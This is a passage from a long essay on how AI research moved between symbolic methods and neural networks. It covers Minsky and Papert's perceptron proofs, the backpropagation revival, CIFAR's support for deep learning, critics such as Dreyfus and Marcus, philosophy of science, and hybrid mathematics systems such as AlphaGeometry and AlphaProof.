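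Supporters of support vector machines objected that neural networks had no training guarantee. The neural-network researchers replied that real data are noisy and irregular, and that good predictions on such data mattered more than a guarantee. Cardon and colleagues describe this as bringing in "a new referee". Judging methods by their predictions also required far more data. LeCun's postcode experiments had used only 9,298 digits, while ImageNet had millions of photographs.

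This describes well how the standards changed, but it doesn't explain why the losing side accepted them. Vision researchers had set up the ImageNet contest and run it for two years before a neural network won, so they lost by their own standard. A controversy can also end because one side's programs work better, and Cardon and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks became more effective in one field after another.

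### Did the goals get easier?

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who works on symbolic and probabilistic reasoning, thinks the field lowered its standards. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, contrasts programs that reason with represented knowledge and programs that fit a function, a rule that turns inputs such as pixels into outputs such as labels, to a large number of examples. Darwiche attributes the success of function fitting to three developments:

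1. Researchers became better at fitting functions, thanks to more data, faster computers and better statistical techniques.
2. They found that some useful tasks correspond to functions simple enough to fit.
3. They changed how they measured success, which Darwiche calls "moving the goalposts".

The third development is clearest in machine translation. Early researchers judged a program by how far it fell short of perfection, because an intelligence agency that misread a document could cause a political crisis. By 2017 people mainly used translation programs on web pages. A reader who knows no French is happy to get the gist of a French page, so a program was judged by how much better it was than no translation at all. Errors also did little harm in other products. A telephone system that fails to understand a caller can pass the call to a person, and someone searching for photographs of cats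 can ignore the occasional dog.

Darwiche was right that learned systems entered the market through tasks that tolerate mistakes, but these systems have since done well on harder tasks. In 2017 he asked whether deep learning could pass a science test at the level of a competent middle-school pupil. Two years later Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam, largely thanks to language models. Many mathematicians now use AI in their research.

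### Is the argument circular?

The strongest objection to the impact-area argument draws on both Cardon and colleagues and Darwiche. If the winners decided which problems, data and scores mattered, then saying that attention follows results means only that researchers follow the winners.

The best reply to the claim that the winners controlled what counted as a result is that people outside the field also chose learned systems. Banks and post offices used neural networks to read cheques and postcodes while the leading conferences were refusing neural-network papers. These customers wanted correct amounts and addresses and had no stake in any theory of intelligence. Outsiders chose symbolic programs too, with Intel using them to check processors and Amazon to check access rules. If the claim were true, these successes would not show up.

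The reply is stronger for some contests than for others, depending on who set the standard and whether they stood to gain.

| Contest | Who set the standard | Stake in the winning method |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, from 1986 | DARPA, with data from IBM | Some, because IBM had a statistical recogniser |
| Postcodes and cheques, 1990s | Post offices and banks | None |
| Translation, from 2002 | IBM researchers, who introduced BLEU | Strong, because IBM had pioneered statistical translation |
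| Images, 2010 to 2012 | Vision researchers | Little, because most of them used hand-designed features |

Translation is the hardest case for the impact-area argument, because the BLEU metric underrated the rule-based system SYSTRAN. Google's later choice of neural translation is only partly independent evidence, since Google had developed the neural system itself. Human raters found fewer errors in that system's translations, which is better evidence, though Google arranged that comparison too.

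Part of Darwiche's complaint still holds, because customers' choices can show which method is more useful to them but not which comes closer to understanding language. The impact-area argument is about where researchers go, though, so it depends only on which method customers find more useful.

### What might have happened otherwise

Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but a few cases are close enough to an experiment to be useful.

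The government programmes of the 1980s partly test whether symbolic AI would have done as well with equal money. They produced working machines, but not the conversation and translation that Japan's planners had hoped for. The sums were small by today's standards. The highest estimate of Cyc's total cost, $200 million over almost forty years, is about a fiftieth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. But Cyc could have used more money only by hiring more staff, whereas deep learning could use it to buy more chips. A fairer test would put sums on today's scale into solvers and search, and nobody ran one while deep learning was rising.

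Without graphics processors, and assuming ordinary processors were 70 times slower, AlexNet's five to six days of training would have taken about a year. If the speed available for a given price doubled every two years, ordinary processors would have needed about twelve years to close that gap, which would move AlexNet's result from 2012 to about 2024. The delay would probably have been shorter, because 70 was the largest speed-up in the 2009 experiment and Google could afford 16,000 ordinary cores. Deep learning would still have arrived later, probably first inside a few rich companies.

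Chips designed for symbolic AI would help some of its methods more than others. Wan and colleagues calculate that their design would run programs that mix neural networks with logical or probabilistic reasoning 12 to 50 times as fast as existing graphics processors. An exhaustive chess search running 50 times as fast would look only one move further ahead, because the number of positions multiplies with each move. SAT solvers would benefit more, since the best recent one solved nearly twice as many problems on a 2019 computer as on a 1999 one. Expert systems would gain almost nothing, because they are limited by the work of writing rules.

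## Do results change a field's mind, or can argument do it?

Nobody can find out what an approach would achieve with proper funding until someone funds it, and someone usually has to argue for that funding. This is a problem for the last step of the impact-area argument, which holds that a minority regains attention only by producing results. Neural-network researchers are the best test of this claim because they were a minority for most of the years from 1969 to 2012 and then won. Their loss of attention is often blamed on a book in which two symbolic researchers criticized their machines, partly by mathematical proof.

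### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what Rosenblatt's perceptrons could compute. In the popular version, they proved that a perceptron cannot compute a simple function, exclusive-or (XOR), and researchers gave up on neural networks.

The output of XOR should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a perceptron has weights w₁ and w₂ and gives 1 when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

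- Neither input is on: the sum is 0 and must not exceed t, so t ≥ 0.
- Only the first is on: w₁ > t.
- Only the second is on: w₂ > t.
- Both are on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find weights that work.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a network in which this hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the sum at the output.

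| Inputs | Hidden unit (threshold 1.5) | Sum at the output | Output (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's theorems were about larger machines, in which a layer of fixed units each took input from part of an image and one trainable unit added up their outputs. Minsky and Papert asked how much of the image a single fixed unit would have to cover. To tell whether the number of black dots is odd or even, which is XOR with many inputs, at least one fixed unit has to take input from the whole image. That defeats the purpose of combining many pieces of local evidence.

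Minsky and Papert proved a similar result about deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. A long figure can be in two pieces, with ends so far apart that no unit covers both. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both separates them again. For a perceptron to classify both single changes correctly, its total must rise when either end changes. When both ends change, the total rises further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Minsky and Papert noted that an ordinary computer could solve the problem with very little memory.

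Neural-network researchers already knew about such limits, and Rosenblatt had written about the connectedness problem repeatedly. Liu's *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (2024) adds that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, and that Minsky had designed many such networks for his 1954 doctoral thesis. But nobody had a good way to train more than one layer. Minsky and Papert dealt with multilayer networks in a few lines, giving their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and inviting others to confirm or reject it. They had no theorem to support that judgement.

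### How the controversy ended

David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt at Cornell, replied to Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. They also can't easily tell which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to imitate human perception, so failing at tasks that people also find hard didn't count against his machine. Block also thought that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the finished structure.

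Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, argues that evidence never settles a scientific controversy by itself, because each side can go on reinterpreting it, and that a controversy ends when one side gathers so many allies and resources that the other can't compete. By 1969 few people were left to defend neural networks. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to applying its learning rule in telephone and antenna engineering. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had lost its funding in 1966 and moved to robotics within symbolic AI. Rosenblatt had small grants from the US Navy's research office, typically $40,000 to $50,000. DARPA could have paid hundreds of thousands but had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

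In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the research in *Perceptrons*. He wrote that part of the motive was that neural networks were absorbing money and effort in misguided attempts at practical applications. He also acknowledged that people had taken the book to prove far more than it did. Hinton encountered this reading as a new graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. He told the University of Edinburgh that nearly everyone there called his work a waste of time because Minsky and Papert had shown it was nonsense.

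Neural networks seem to have been losing ground before Minsky's book appeared, which makes it harder to credit their decline to argument. When Nils Nilsson applied to SRI in 1961, a researcher there warned him that joining the neural-network group could damage his reputation. Allen Newell judged that symbolic AI had essentially become a separate approach by 1965, and Michael Arbib, who worked on neural networks throughout the period, thought that funders and computer science departments had changed their priorities before the book came out. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Nilsson said the main reason for the decline was that nobody could train multilayer networks. Minsky said in 1981 that his book had put a stop to thousands of papers, but he later told Olazaran that the real trouble had been a lack of good ideas.

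Olazaran concludes that nothing made Minsky and Papert's position intrinsically better than Rosenblatt's. This is fair for multilayer networks, where both sides were guessing, but it goes too far for the dispute as a whole. In the 1960s symbolic programs were proving theorems and solving algebra problems, while Rosenblatt's side could not train the machines it considered interesting. Researchers were already leaving neural networks because of poor results. Minsky and Papert's authority then helped persuade the next generation that results would never come, and people kept believing this after the evidence no longer supported it. Argument can therefore prolong the neglect of a minority approach, even if it did not cause the neglect in this case.

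### Backpropagation and the revival of 1986

Training several layers is hard because the training data doesn't include correct outputs for the hidden units. Widrow's units also switched abruptly from off to on. If a hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and its weighted inputs sum to 1.2, a small increase in one weight doesn't change the output, so the training program can't detect whether the increase helped.

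Backpropagation works with units whose output rises smoothly, so every small change has some effect. Suppose that raising a weight by 0.01 raises a hidden unit's output by 0.002, and that each 0.1 added to this output lowers the network's error by 0.05. Raising the weight then lowers the error by 0.002 × (0.05 / 0.1) = 0.001. Backpropagation computes all these products in one pass, from the output back to the first layer.

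Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation as a doctoral student in the early 1970s. In recollections that Liu collects, Werbos says that Minsky declined to get involved because biologists believed neurons produced only ones and zeros. Werbos also recalls that after he simplified the method, his thesis committee agreed it would work but called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

People who believed in neural networks also resisted backpropagation. When the psychologist David Rumelhart proposed it in the early 1980s, Hinton argued that it would fail, partly because training would get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although better settings exist. Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, his own more elegant design, and tried backpropagation only when that did not work. In an early test the hidden units looked wrong to him, and he nearly gave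 up before he noticed that the error was zero. According to Hinton, researchers accepted the local-minimum objection for many years without checking whether networks got stuck.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986. That year Rumelhart's group also published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*, and its first printing sold out within weeks. The group had little to show in practical applications. One of its demonstration networks learned XOR after 2,232 rounds of training, and Papert asked whether people should be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

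Supporters of neural networks also had a good argument, which Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard published in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person recognises a face in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain can therefore take no more than about 100 steps in a row, so it must use a great many neurons at once. AI programs of the time needed millions of steps. Olazaran describes how Rumelhart's group combined such arguments with new interest in parallel computers and with symbolic AI's troubles in recognising patterns.

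The revival therefore counts against the claim that only results change a field's mind. A minority drew thousands of people back with a new method, small demonstrations and persuasive reasoning, before it had much that outsiders could use. But most of them left again within about ten years.

### What patient money and a new name did

Hinton kept arguing for neural networks, and in a 1992 article for *Scientific American* he predicted that research on how they learn would eventually make many new applications possible. Within a few years the leading conferences were refusing papers on the subject, and his prediction took about twenty years to come true.

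The group survived partly because a few people and institutions were willing to support researchers they didn't necessarily agree with. Newell thought neural networks were nonsense, but he told colleagues at Carnegie Mellon that a large AI department should have one person working on them in case they turned out to matter. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported Hinton from 1987. In 2004, Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start its Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*), which Hinton led for ten years. LeCun and Andrew Ng were early members, and Ng's Stanford group later trained networks on graphics processors.

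In 2005 the programme held a week-long summer school in Toronto for 28 selected students. According to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, the institute first renewed the programme in 2008, a year before Hinton's students obtained their first good speech results. Its backers therefore committed to it twice without a recent success in an impact area. *Turing Award honours CIFAR's 'pioneers of AI'* (Farrow, 2019) reports that Hinton later called the programme "crucial" because it put the best people in contact. CIFAR has an interest in this story, and nobody knows what the group would have done without the programme. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had university posts and would probably have carried on, but with fewer students and less contact.

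The group also changed its vocabulary. By the mid-2000s the words "neural network" could get a paper rejected, and after 2006 Hinton and his colleagues increasingly wrote about "deep learning". Others had used the phrase before, but it now also helped the group argue its case, because it implied that support vector machines were shallow. LeCun has recalled that when the organisers of NIPS turned down a workshop on deep learning in 2007, the group held its own nearby with funding from CIFAR.

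The new name came with a technical idea, pretraining, which speech researchers later found to matter much less than they had thought. The name and the theory attracted people to work that succeeded largely for other reasons. After it succeeded, outsiders changed its name again. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that he tried to stop people from calling neural networks "AI", which to him meant the symbolic approach. Politicians, funders and companies preferred "AI", which let symbolic researchers ask for a share of the money.

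| Years | What the neural-network group had | Response of other AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–1985 | Arguments, but no accepted way to train several layers | Little interest, especially in the United States |
| 1986–1994 | Backpropagation, demonstrations and a few commercial uses | Great interest, which then faded |
| 1995–2008 | Canadian money from 2004, the new name from 2006 | Rejection by the leading conferences for most of the period |
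| 2009–2012 | Wins on shared tests of speech and image recognition | Rapid adoption |

Funding and the new name "deep learning" came before the results and did not persuade most researchers. Neural networks won them over within a few years by doing best on tests that speech and vision researchers already trusted. But the people who built those winning systems were still in the field partly because earlier funding had paid for workshops and students when the case for neural networks was weak.

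### Hubert Dreyfus: right about rules, and mostly ignored

Dreyfus criticised AI from outside the field and had no rival system to offer. He expanded the argument of his 1965 RAND Corporation report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, into a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought AI researchers were wrong to assume that early success on simple problems would extend steadily to intelligence. He argued that people who play chess or hold a conversation rely on a background sense of the situation, notice what matters in it and tolerate ambiguity, rather than searching through explicit possibilities. In his view, nobody could turn all of this into rules.

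AI researchers mostly responded to Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of their field with contempt. Papert wrote a rebuttal subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. In 1967 a chess program from MIT beat Dreyfus. His opponents enjoyed treating the loss as a refutation, although he had described the weakness of existing programs and had not proved that better ones were impossible. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, recalled being the only member of the AI community there willing to be seen having lunch with Dreyfus.

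MYCIN's advice on cholera and the cost of maintaining XCON's rules later showed that Dreyfus had identified a real weakness. But the symbolic researchers who acknowledged it, such as McCarthy, took it as a reason to look for better logic. Dreyfus did change some minds. Terry Winograd, whose language-understanding program had helped convince people in Edinburgh that symbolic AI was the right approach, talked with Dreyfus and became a critic of symbolic AI in the 1980s. The field, however, changed direction only when statistical methods began to outperform symbolic ones on tests.

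Dreyfus judged neural networks less well. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, welcomed their revival, but suspected that a network would need human needs and something like a human body to generalise as people do. Language models have since learned from data to converse, translate and write programs. People can still doubt that these models understand the world as humans do, but lacking human needs and a body has not held them back in the way he expected.

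### Gary Marcus and the wall

Marcus has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, when his doctoral research challenged neural-network accounts of how children learn the past tense. He founded two AI companies and sold one to Uber, but most of his influence comes from books, articles and public debates. In his 2022 Nautilus article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he made a forecast and recommended an alternative.

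Marcus forecast that scaling might be "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He argued that Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words, not how well they understand them, and that their scaling laws were observations that could stop holding. He cited research in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. As an example, he gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

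Marcus's alternative was hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. He argued that people have already written much of the world's knowledge in symbolic form, and that symbols handle arithmetic and relations between parts and wholes more reliably than networks do. His best evidence was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one.

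Hinton had forecast the opposite in a conversation with Hanson in *What is AI?* (2022), published a month before Marcus's article. He said there would be no new winter because neural networks "really work". When earlier winters came, he said, they had not been running people's lives, apart from a few uses such as reading cheques. His reasoning was close to the impact-area argument.

LeCun's replies were sometimes dismissive. He once wrote on social media that Marcus had never made a valuable recommendation. In June 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning gave a fuller answer in the magazine *Noema*. They wrote that critics had announced an insurmountable wall many times, and each had turned out to be a temporary hurdle. They did not deny that intelligent systems may need to manipulate symbols, but they disagreed with Marcus about whether designers have to build that ability in or a network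 can learn it.

Marcus's forecast failed quickly. Nineteen days after his article appeared, Hoffmann and colleagues published Chinchilla, which improved on far larger models by training on more text. In June 2022 Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on scientific and mathematical text, solved 50% of a collection of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters had predicted in 2021 that the best score by then would be about 13%. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5% on puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, where people score about 94%. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary English without a proof assistant. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since late 2024 than it did before.

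Marcus was right about some other things. Language models still state falsehoods confidently, so fluent text isn't necessarily reliable. He was also right to mock Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Hinton later conceded that he had spoken too broadly. LeCun himself thinks that predicting text will not be enough for human-level intelligence. Marcus also correctly pointed out that some of the most successful systems of the period, including AlphaGo, combined networks with search.

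Marcus's advocacy did not bring much funding to symbolic methods. He blames Hinton's hostility. By his account, Hinton compared symbols at a 2015 workshop to the aether, the imaginary substance that physicists once thought carried light, and later told him to go away. Hinton has also said publicly that further investment in symbolic approaches would be a mistake. Companies have since connected language models to programs and proof checkers, mostly because it improved their products, though Marcus and others now call this a vindication.

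### When is it reasonable to back an unproven approach?

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that researchers with different paradigms disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution. Block and Minsky, for example, disagreed about whether a perceptron should be able to count dots. Kuhn thought a new paradigm wins converts most effectively by solving the problems that defeated the old one. But it usually starts with few solved problems, so its first supporters have to choose it on faith. He also thought that scientists don't give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it, which would explain why Dreyfus's criticism had so little effect.

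Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted a rational account of scientific change. He called a research programme progressive if its supporters keep predicting new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they mainly adjust it to explain failures. By 1992 Dreyfus was calling symbolic AI a degenerating programme. Before training Chinchilla, its developers predicted that it would beat Gopher, which is a mark of a progressive programme. Adding a rule to an expert system after each mistake was closer to degeneration, although it often made the system more useful.

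Lakatos also thought that critics should be lenient with young programmes, because they may need decades to become progressive. He thought a researcher may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme that might recover, but he allowed journals to refuse such researchers' papers and foundations to refuse them money. On this view, Hinton was entitled to continue in the 1990s even though conferences were entitled to reject his work. Lakatos offers little help to a foundation deciding which of several struggling programmes to support.

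In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting an approach from pursuing it. He argued that researchers should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but may reasonably pursue one that is improving faster. Suppose an established method has solved 100 problems and solves two more each year, while a new one has solved ten, six of them in the last year. Someone who needs a solution today should use the established method, but someone choosing a doctoral topic has good reason to try the new one.

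Laudan's distinction fits translation well, where researchers moved to statistical methods while rule-based programs still served users better. It also fits neural networks in 1986, but not in 2004, when they were improving slowly by most people's measures. CIFAR's decision that year was a bet on particular people and an idea, which is closer to the faith Kuhn described than to Laudan's rule.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

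Factors other than results and arguments also decide who enters a field. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Among 12,935 eminent American life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used a program that measures how similar two papers are to define about 3,000 small subfields around these scientists' work. They compared these with about 31,000 matched subfields around eminent scientists who had not died.

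After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about a fifth relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by about 8.6%, offsetting the whole loss within five years. The newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield, drew on different earlier work and were especially likely to produce highly cited papers. Few of the scientists controlled grants or journals when they died, so outsiders had probably stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge a leader in the subfield.

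This is good evidence that one respected person can keep useful ideas out of a field, since scientists' deaths are unlikely to depend on how promising the outsiders' ideas were. The study does not show that the dead scientists had been wrong, or that their opponents needed only to wait. An 8.6% increase is also far smaller than a change of paradigm, and the life sciences have few contests that rank rival methods by a single score. In computer vision, the losers of the 2012 ImageNet contest adopted the winning method within a year or two. Planck's remark seems to apply best where researchers can keep disputing which side's results are better.

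### How a minority can last until it has results

The last step of the impact-area argument correctly explains how the neural-network group finally won over the majority, but it doesn't fully explain how a minority survives or finds recruits. In 1986 and 2004, people joined or funded neural-network research mainly because of what they thought it might do. Researchers had to persuade them by argument.

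The most valuable sponsors did not rely on the rival school's judgement, which is why CIFAR could continue its support while conferences were refusing papers. Work in neighbouring fields also helped in the 1970s, when people kept studying neural networks as models of memory and the brain, and engineers kept using Widrow's learning rule. Summer schools brought in students when departments were no longer sending them. Finally, neural network researchers needed a test that their opponents accepted. ImageNet met that need because it was the vision researchers' own contest, while LeCun's earlier postcode reader had worked without settling the argument with them.

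The same support can keep an unsuccessful approach going. Cyc had decades of continuous funding, a committed leader and a good argument, but it never produced the learning system that Lenat had promised. Anyone studying only neural networks would conclude that patience works, because most groups that waited and got nothing never have their histories written. A sponsor can reduce the risk of funding a failing approach for too long by asking for small experiments whose results would look different if the approach were failing. Backpropagation had such experiments from the start, although one of them took 2,232 rounds to learn XOR.

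## Have symbolic methods regained attention since 2024?

Symbolic researchers are now the minority, as neural-network researchers were before 2012, and some of them think their field is due for a similar return. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a return. Symbolic methods could win a larger share of papers and money. They could prove essential to solving important problems. Or symbolic programs could again perform best on some important task without help from a neural network. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a system that pairs a neural network with a logical checker might settle a famous problem while hardly any students take up logic.

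### Papers and money

Symbolic methods have not regained their share of papers, going by the 2026 figures from AAAI and ICLR. But researchers who combine them with deep learning have become better organised. Their yearly workshop, which started in 2005, has grown into a conference, and in 2023 they founded a journal. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), presented at AAAI, argues against the idea that scaling is all AI needs, and calls neurosymbolic methods the most promising path to programs that both recognise patterns and reason robustly.

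Logic has also lost visibility in places where it was once strong. Avigad searched Carnegie Mellon's web pages about its AI history, degrees and courses and did not find the word "logic" once, although Newell and Simon had worked there.

Evidence on neurosymbolic funding is patchy because nobody seems to publish a total. According to Scientific American, IBM backs neurosymbolic techniques as a path to human-level AI. Harmonic, a start-up that builds programs to write machine-checked proofs, raised $120 million in November 2025. That is a lot for a company working on formal logic, but Anthropic's computing bill came to nearly as much per day in the third quarter of 2026. Harmonic also trains neural networks, so its investors were not betting on a return to hand-written rules.

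### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

The best-known hybrid results come from mathematics. In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which proves theorems about points, lines and circles. It combines a symbolic engine, which draws conclusions by fixed rules, with a language model that suggests additions to the figure.

Suppose the engine has no ready-made rule for triangles with two equal sides, and the task is to show that if sides AB and AC are equal, the angles at B and C are too.

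1. The engine applies its rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here it gets nowhere.
2. The language model suggests a new point, such as M, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again. The triangles ABM and ACM now have three pairs of equal sides, so they have the same shape and size, and the angles at B and C are equal.
4. If the engine had still not reached the goal, the model would have suggested another point.

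A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the engine derives every step. The engine also helped train the model by working out the consequences of random figures, which gave the developers 100 million artificial examples without using human-written proofs.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, describe a successor to AlphaGeometry with a larger language model and an engine more than 300 times as fast. It solved 84% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) from 2000 to 2024, while the original solved 54%. The developers could state only 88% of the problems in the program's language, which cannot express solid geometry or inequalities. About three quarters of its failures were therefore problems it could not attempt.

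### What happens without the network

Other researchers have tested how much AlphaGeometry's language model adds by leaving it out. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) combined older symbolic techniques with Wu's method, from the 1970s, which turns a figure into polynomial equations. They solved 21 of the 30 IMO problems that the AlphaGeometry team had translated into its formal language, four fewer than AlphaGeometry's announced total.

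In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) reported that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong. They also wrote an engine about 20 times as fast as the original. This new engine solved 25 problems when it added points at random. Their full program, HAGeo, gives priority to points with a special property, such as lying where three lines meet, which it finds by measuring the figure numerically. It uses no neural network and runs on ordinary processors.

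| System | Neural network | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Older symbolic methods combined | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 24 |
| Faster engine with random points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry with the polynomial method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

On these problems, random guesses with a faster engine did about as well as a network trained on 100 million examples. HAGeo is the best recent example of a symbolic program that competes with neural ones on its own. But AlphaGeometry2 still beat it, and 30 problems are too few to distinguish between programs with similar scores. The problems are also fairly easy by olympiad standards. Users of a Chinese mathematics platform rated their difficulty at 2.85 out of 7 on average, against 3.47 for a larger collection of 409 problems compiled by Duan and colleagues. HAGeo's designers also knew the 30 problems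 in advance, which makes a good score easier to reach.

### AlphaProof and Lean

Most mathematics has no engine like AlphaGeometry's, which can derive nearly everything of interest from a short list of rules. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, covers algebra and number theory by working in Lean, a proof assistant. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers 2m and 2n is even, a person or program must supply a number whose double is the sum. Lean accepts m + n because 2(m + n) = 2m + 2n, but rejects m × n, however convincing the explanation.

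Lean's verdict can serve as a training signal, much as a win or a loss did when AlphaZero taught itself chess. Few people write proofs in Lean, though, so the developers had to create their own practice material. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof learned:

1. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Different versions of each problem brought the total to some 80 million statements.
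2. A second network searched for steps that would prove or disprove each statement.
3. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the network more likely to choose similar steps.
4. When it met a hard new problem, the program generated variations on it and practised on those before trying the original again.

In July 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together solved four of the six IMO problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem in the contest, which only five contestants had solved, but neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Specialists first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the programs spent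 up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

The result depended on a great deal of human work. Google DeepMind thanked the volunteers who write Mathlib, Lean's library of formal definitions and proofs, and said AlphaProof would have been impossible without them. People build Mathlib much as they built Cyc, by writing down knowledge piece by piece in a logical language. But Cyc was mostly closed to outsiders, while anyone can use or extend Mathlib, and Lean checks every addition. Mathematics, unlike common sense, also has definitions that everyone can agree on.

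### Gold medals in ordinary English

At the 2024 contest, Google DeepMind also tried a system that reasoned in ordinary language, and called the results promising. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold with that approach. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, seven more than the 2024 hybrid. They read the questions as the contestants did, worked within the same time limits and wrote proofs for people to mark.

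Lean-based systems also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. Aristotle combines a language model that plans in ordinary language with a search for formal steps. Two other Lean systems solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard contest for North American undergraduates, and a third solved 11.

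The two kinds of system reached about the same level in the same year, so a symbolic checker was evidently not essential for solving olympiad problems. This weakens the case that AlphaProof was a decisive result for symbolic methods. A checker can still give confidence in a proof that no expert has read. Expert markers can read a few pages for each of six problems, but they can't keep up with a machine that produces hundreds of papers.

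### Theorems proved in 2026

OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Lean, a proof checker, rejects a step with a wrong sign, but only if someone has put the proof into Lean. The Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable code, so roughly 400 did not.

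Companies have taken more care with the most famous problems. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, along with a Lean version. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

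Lean can be used to search for a proof or to check one already found. AlphaProof searches for proofs inside Lean from the start. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the company's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October and put it into Lean the next day. Lean confirmed that proof after it was found, but it may also have helped indirectly if OpenAI used it to grade practice problems during training.

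A checker guarantees that a statement follows from Lean's axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Intel's engineers had the same problem when they correctly proved that part of a processor followed a protocol, but the protocol itself was faulty.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

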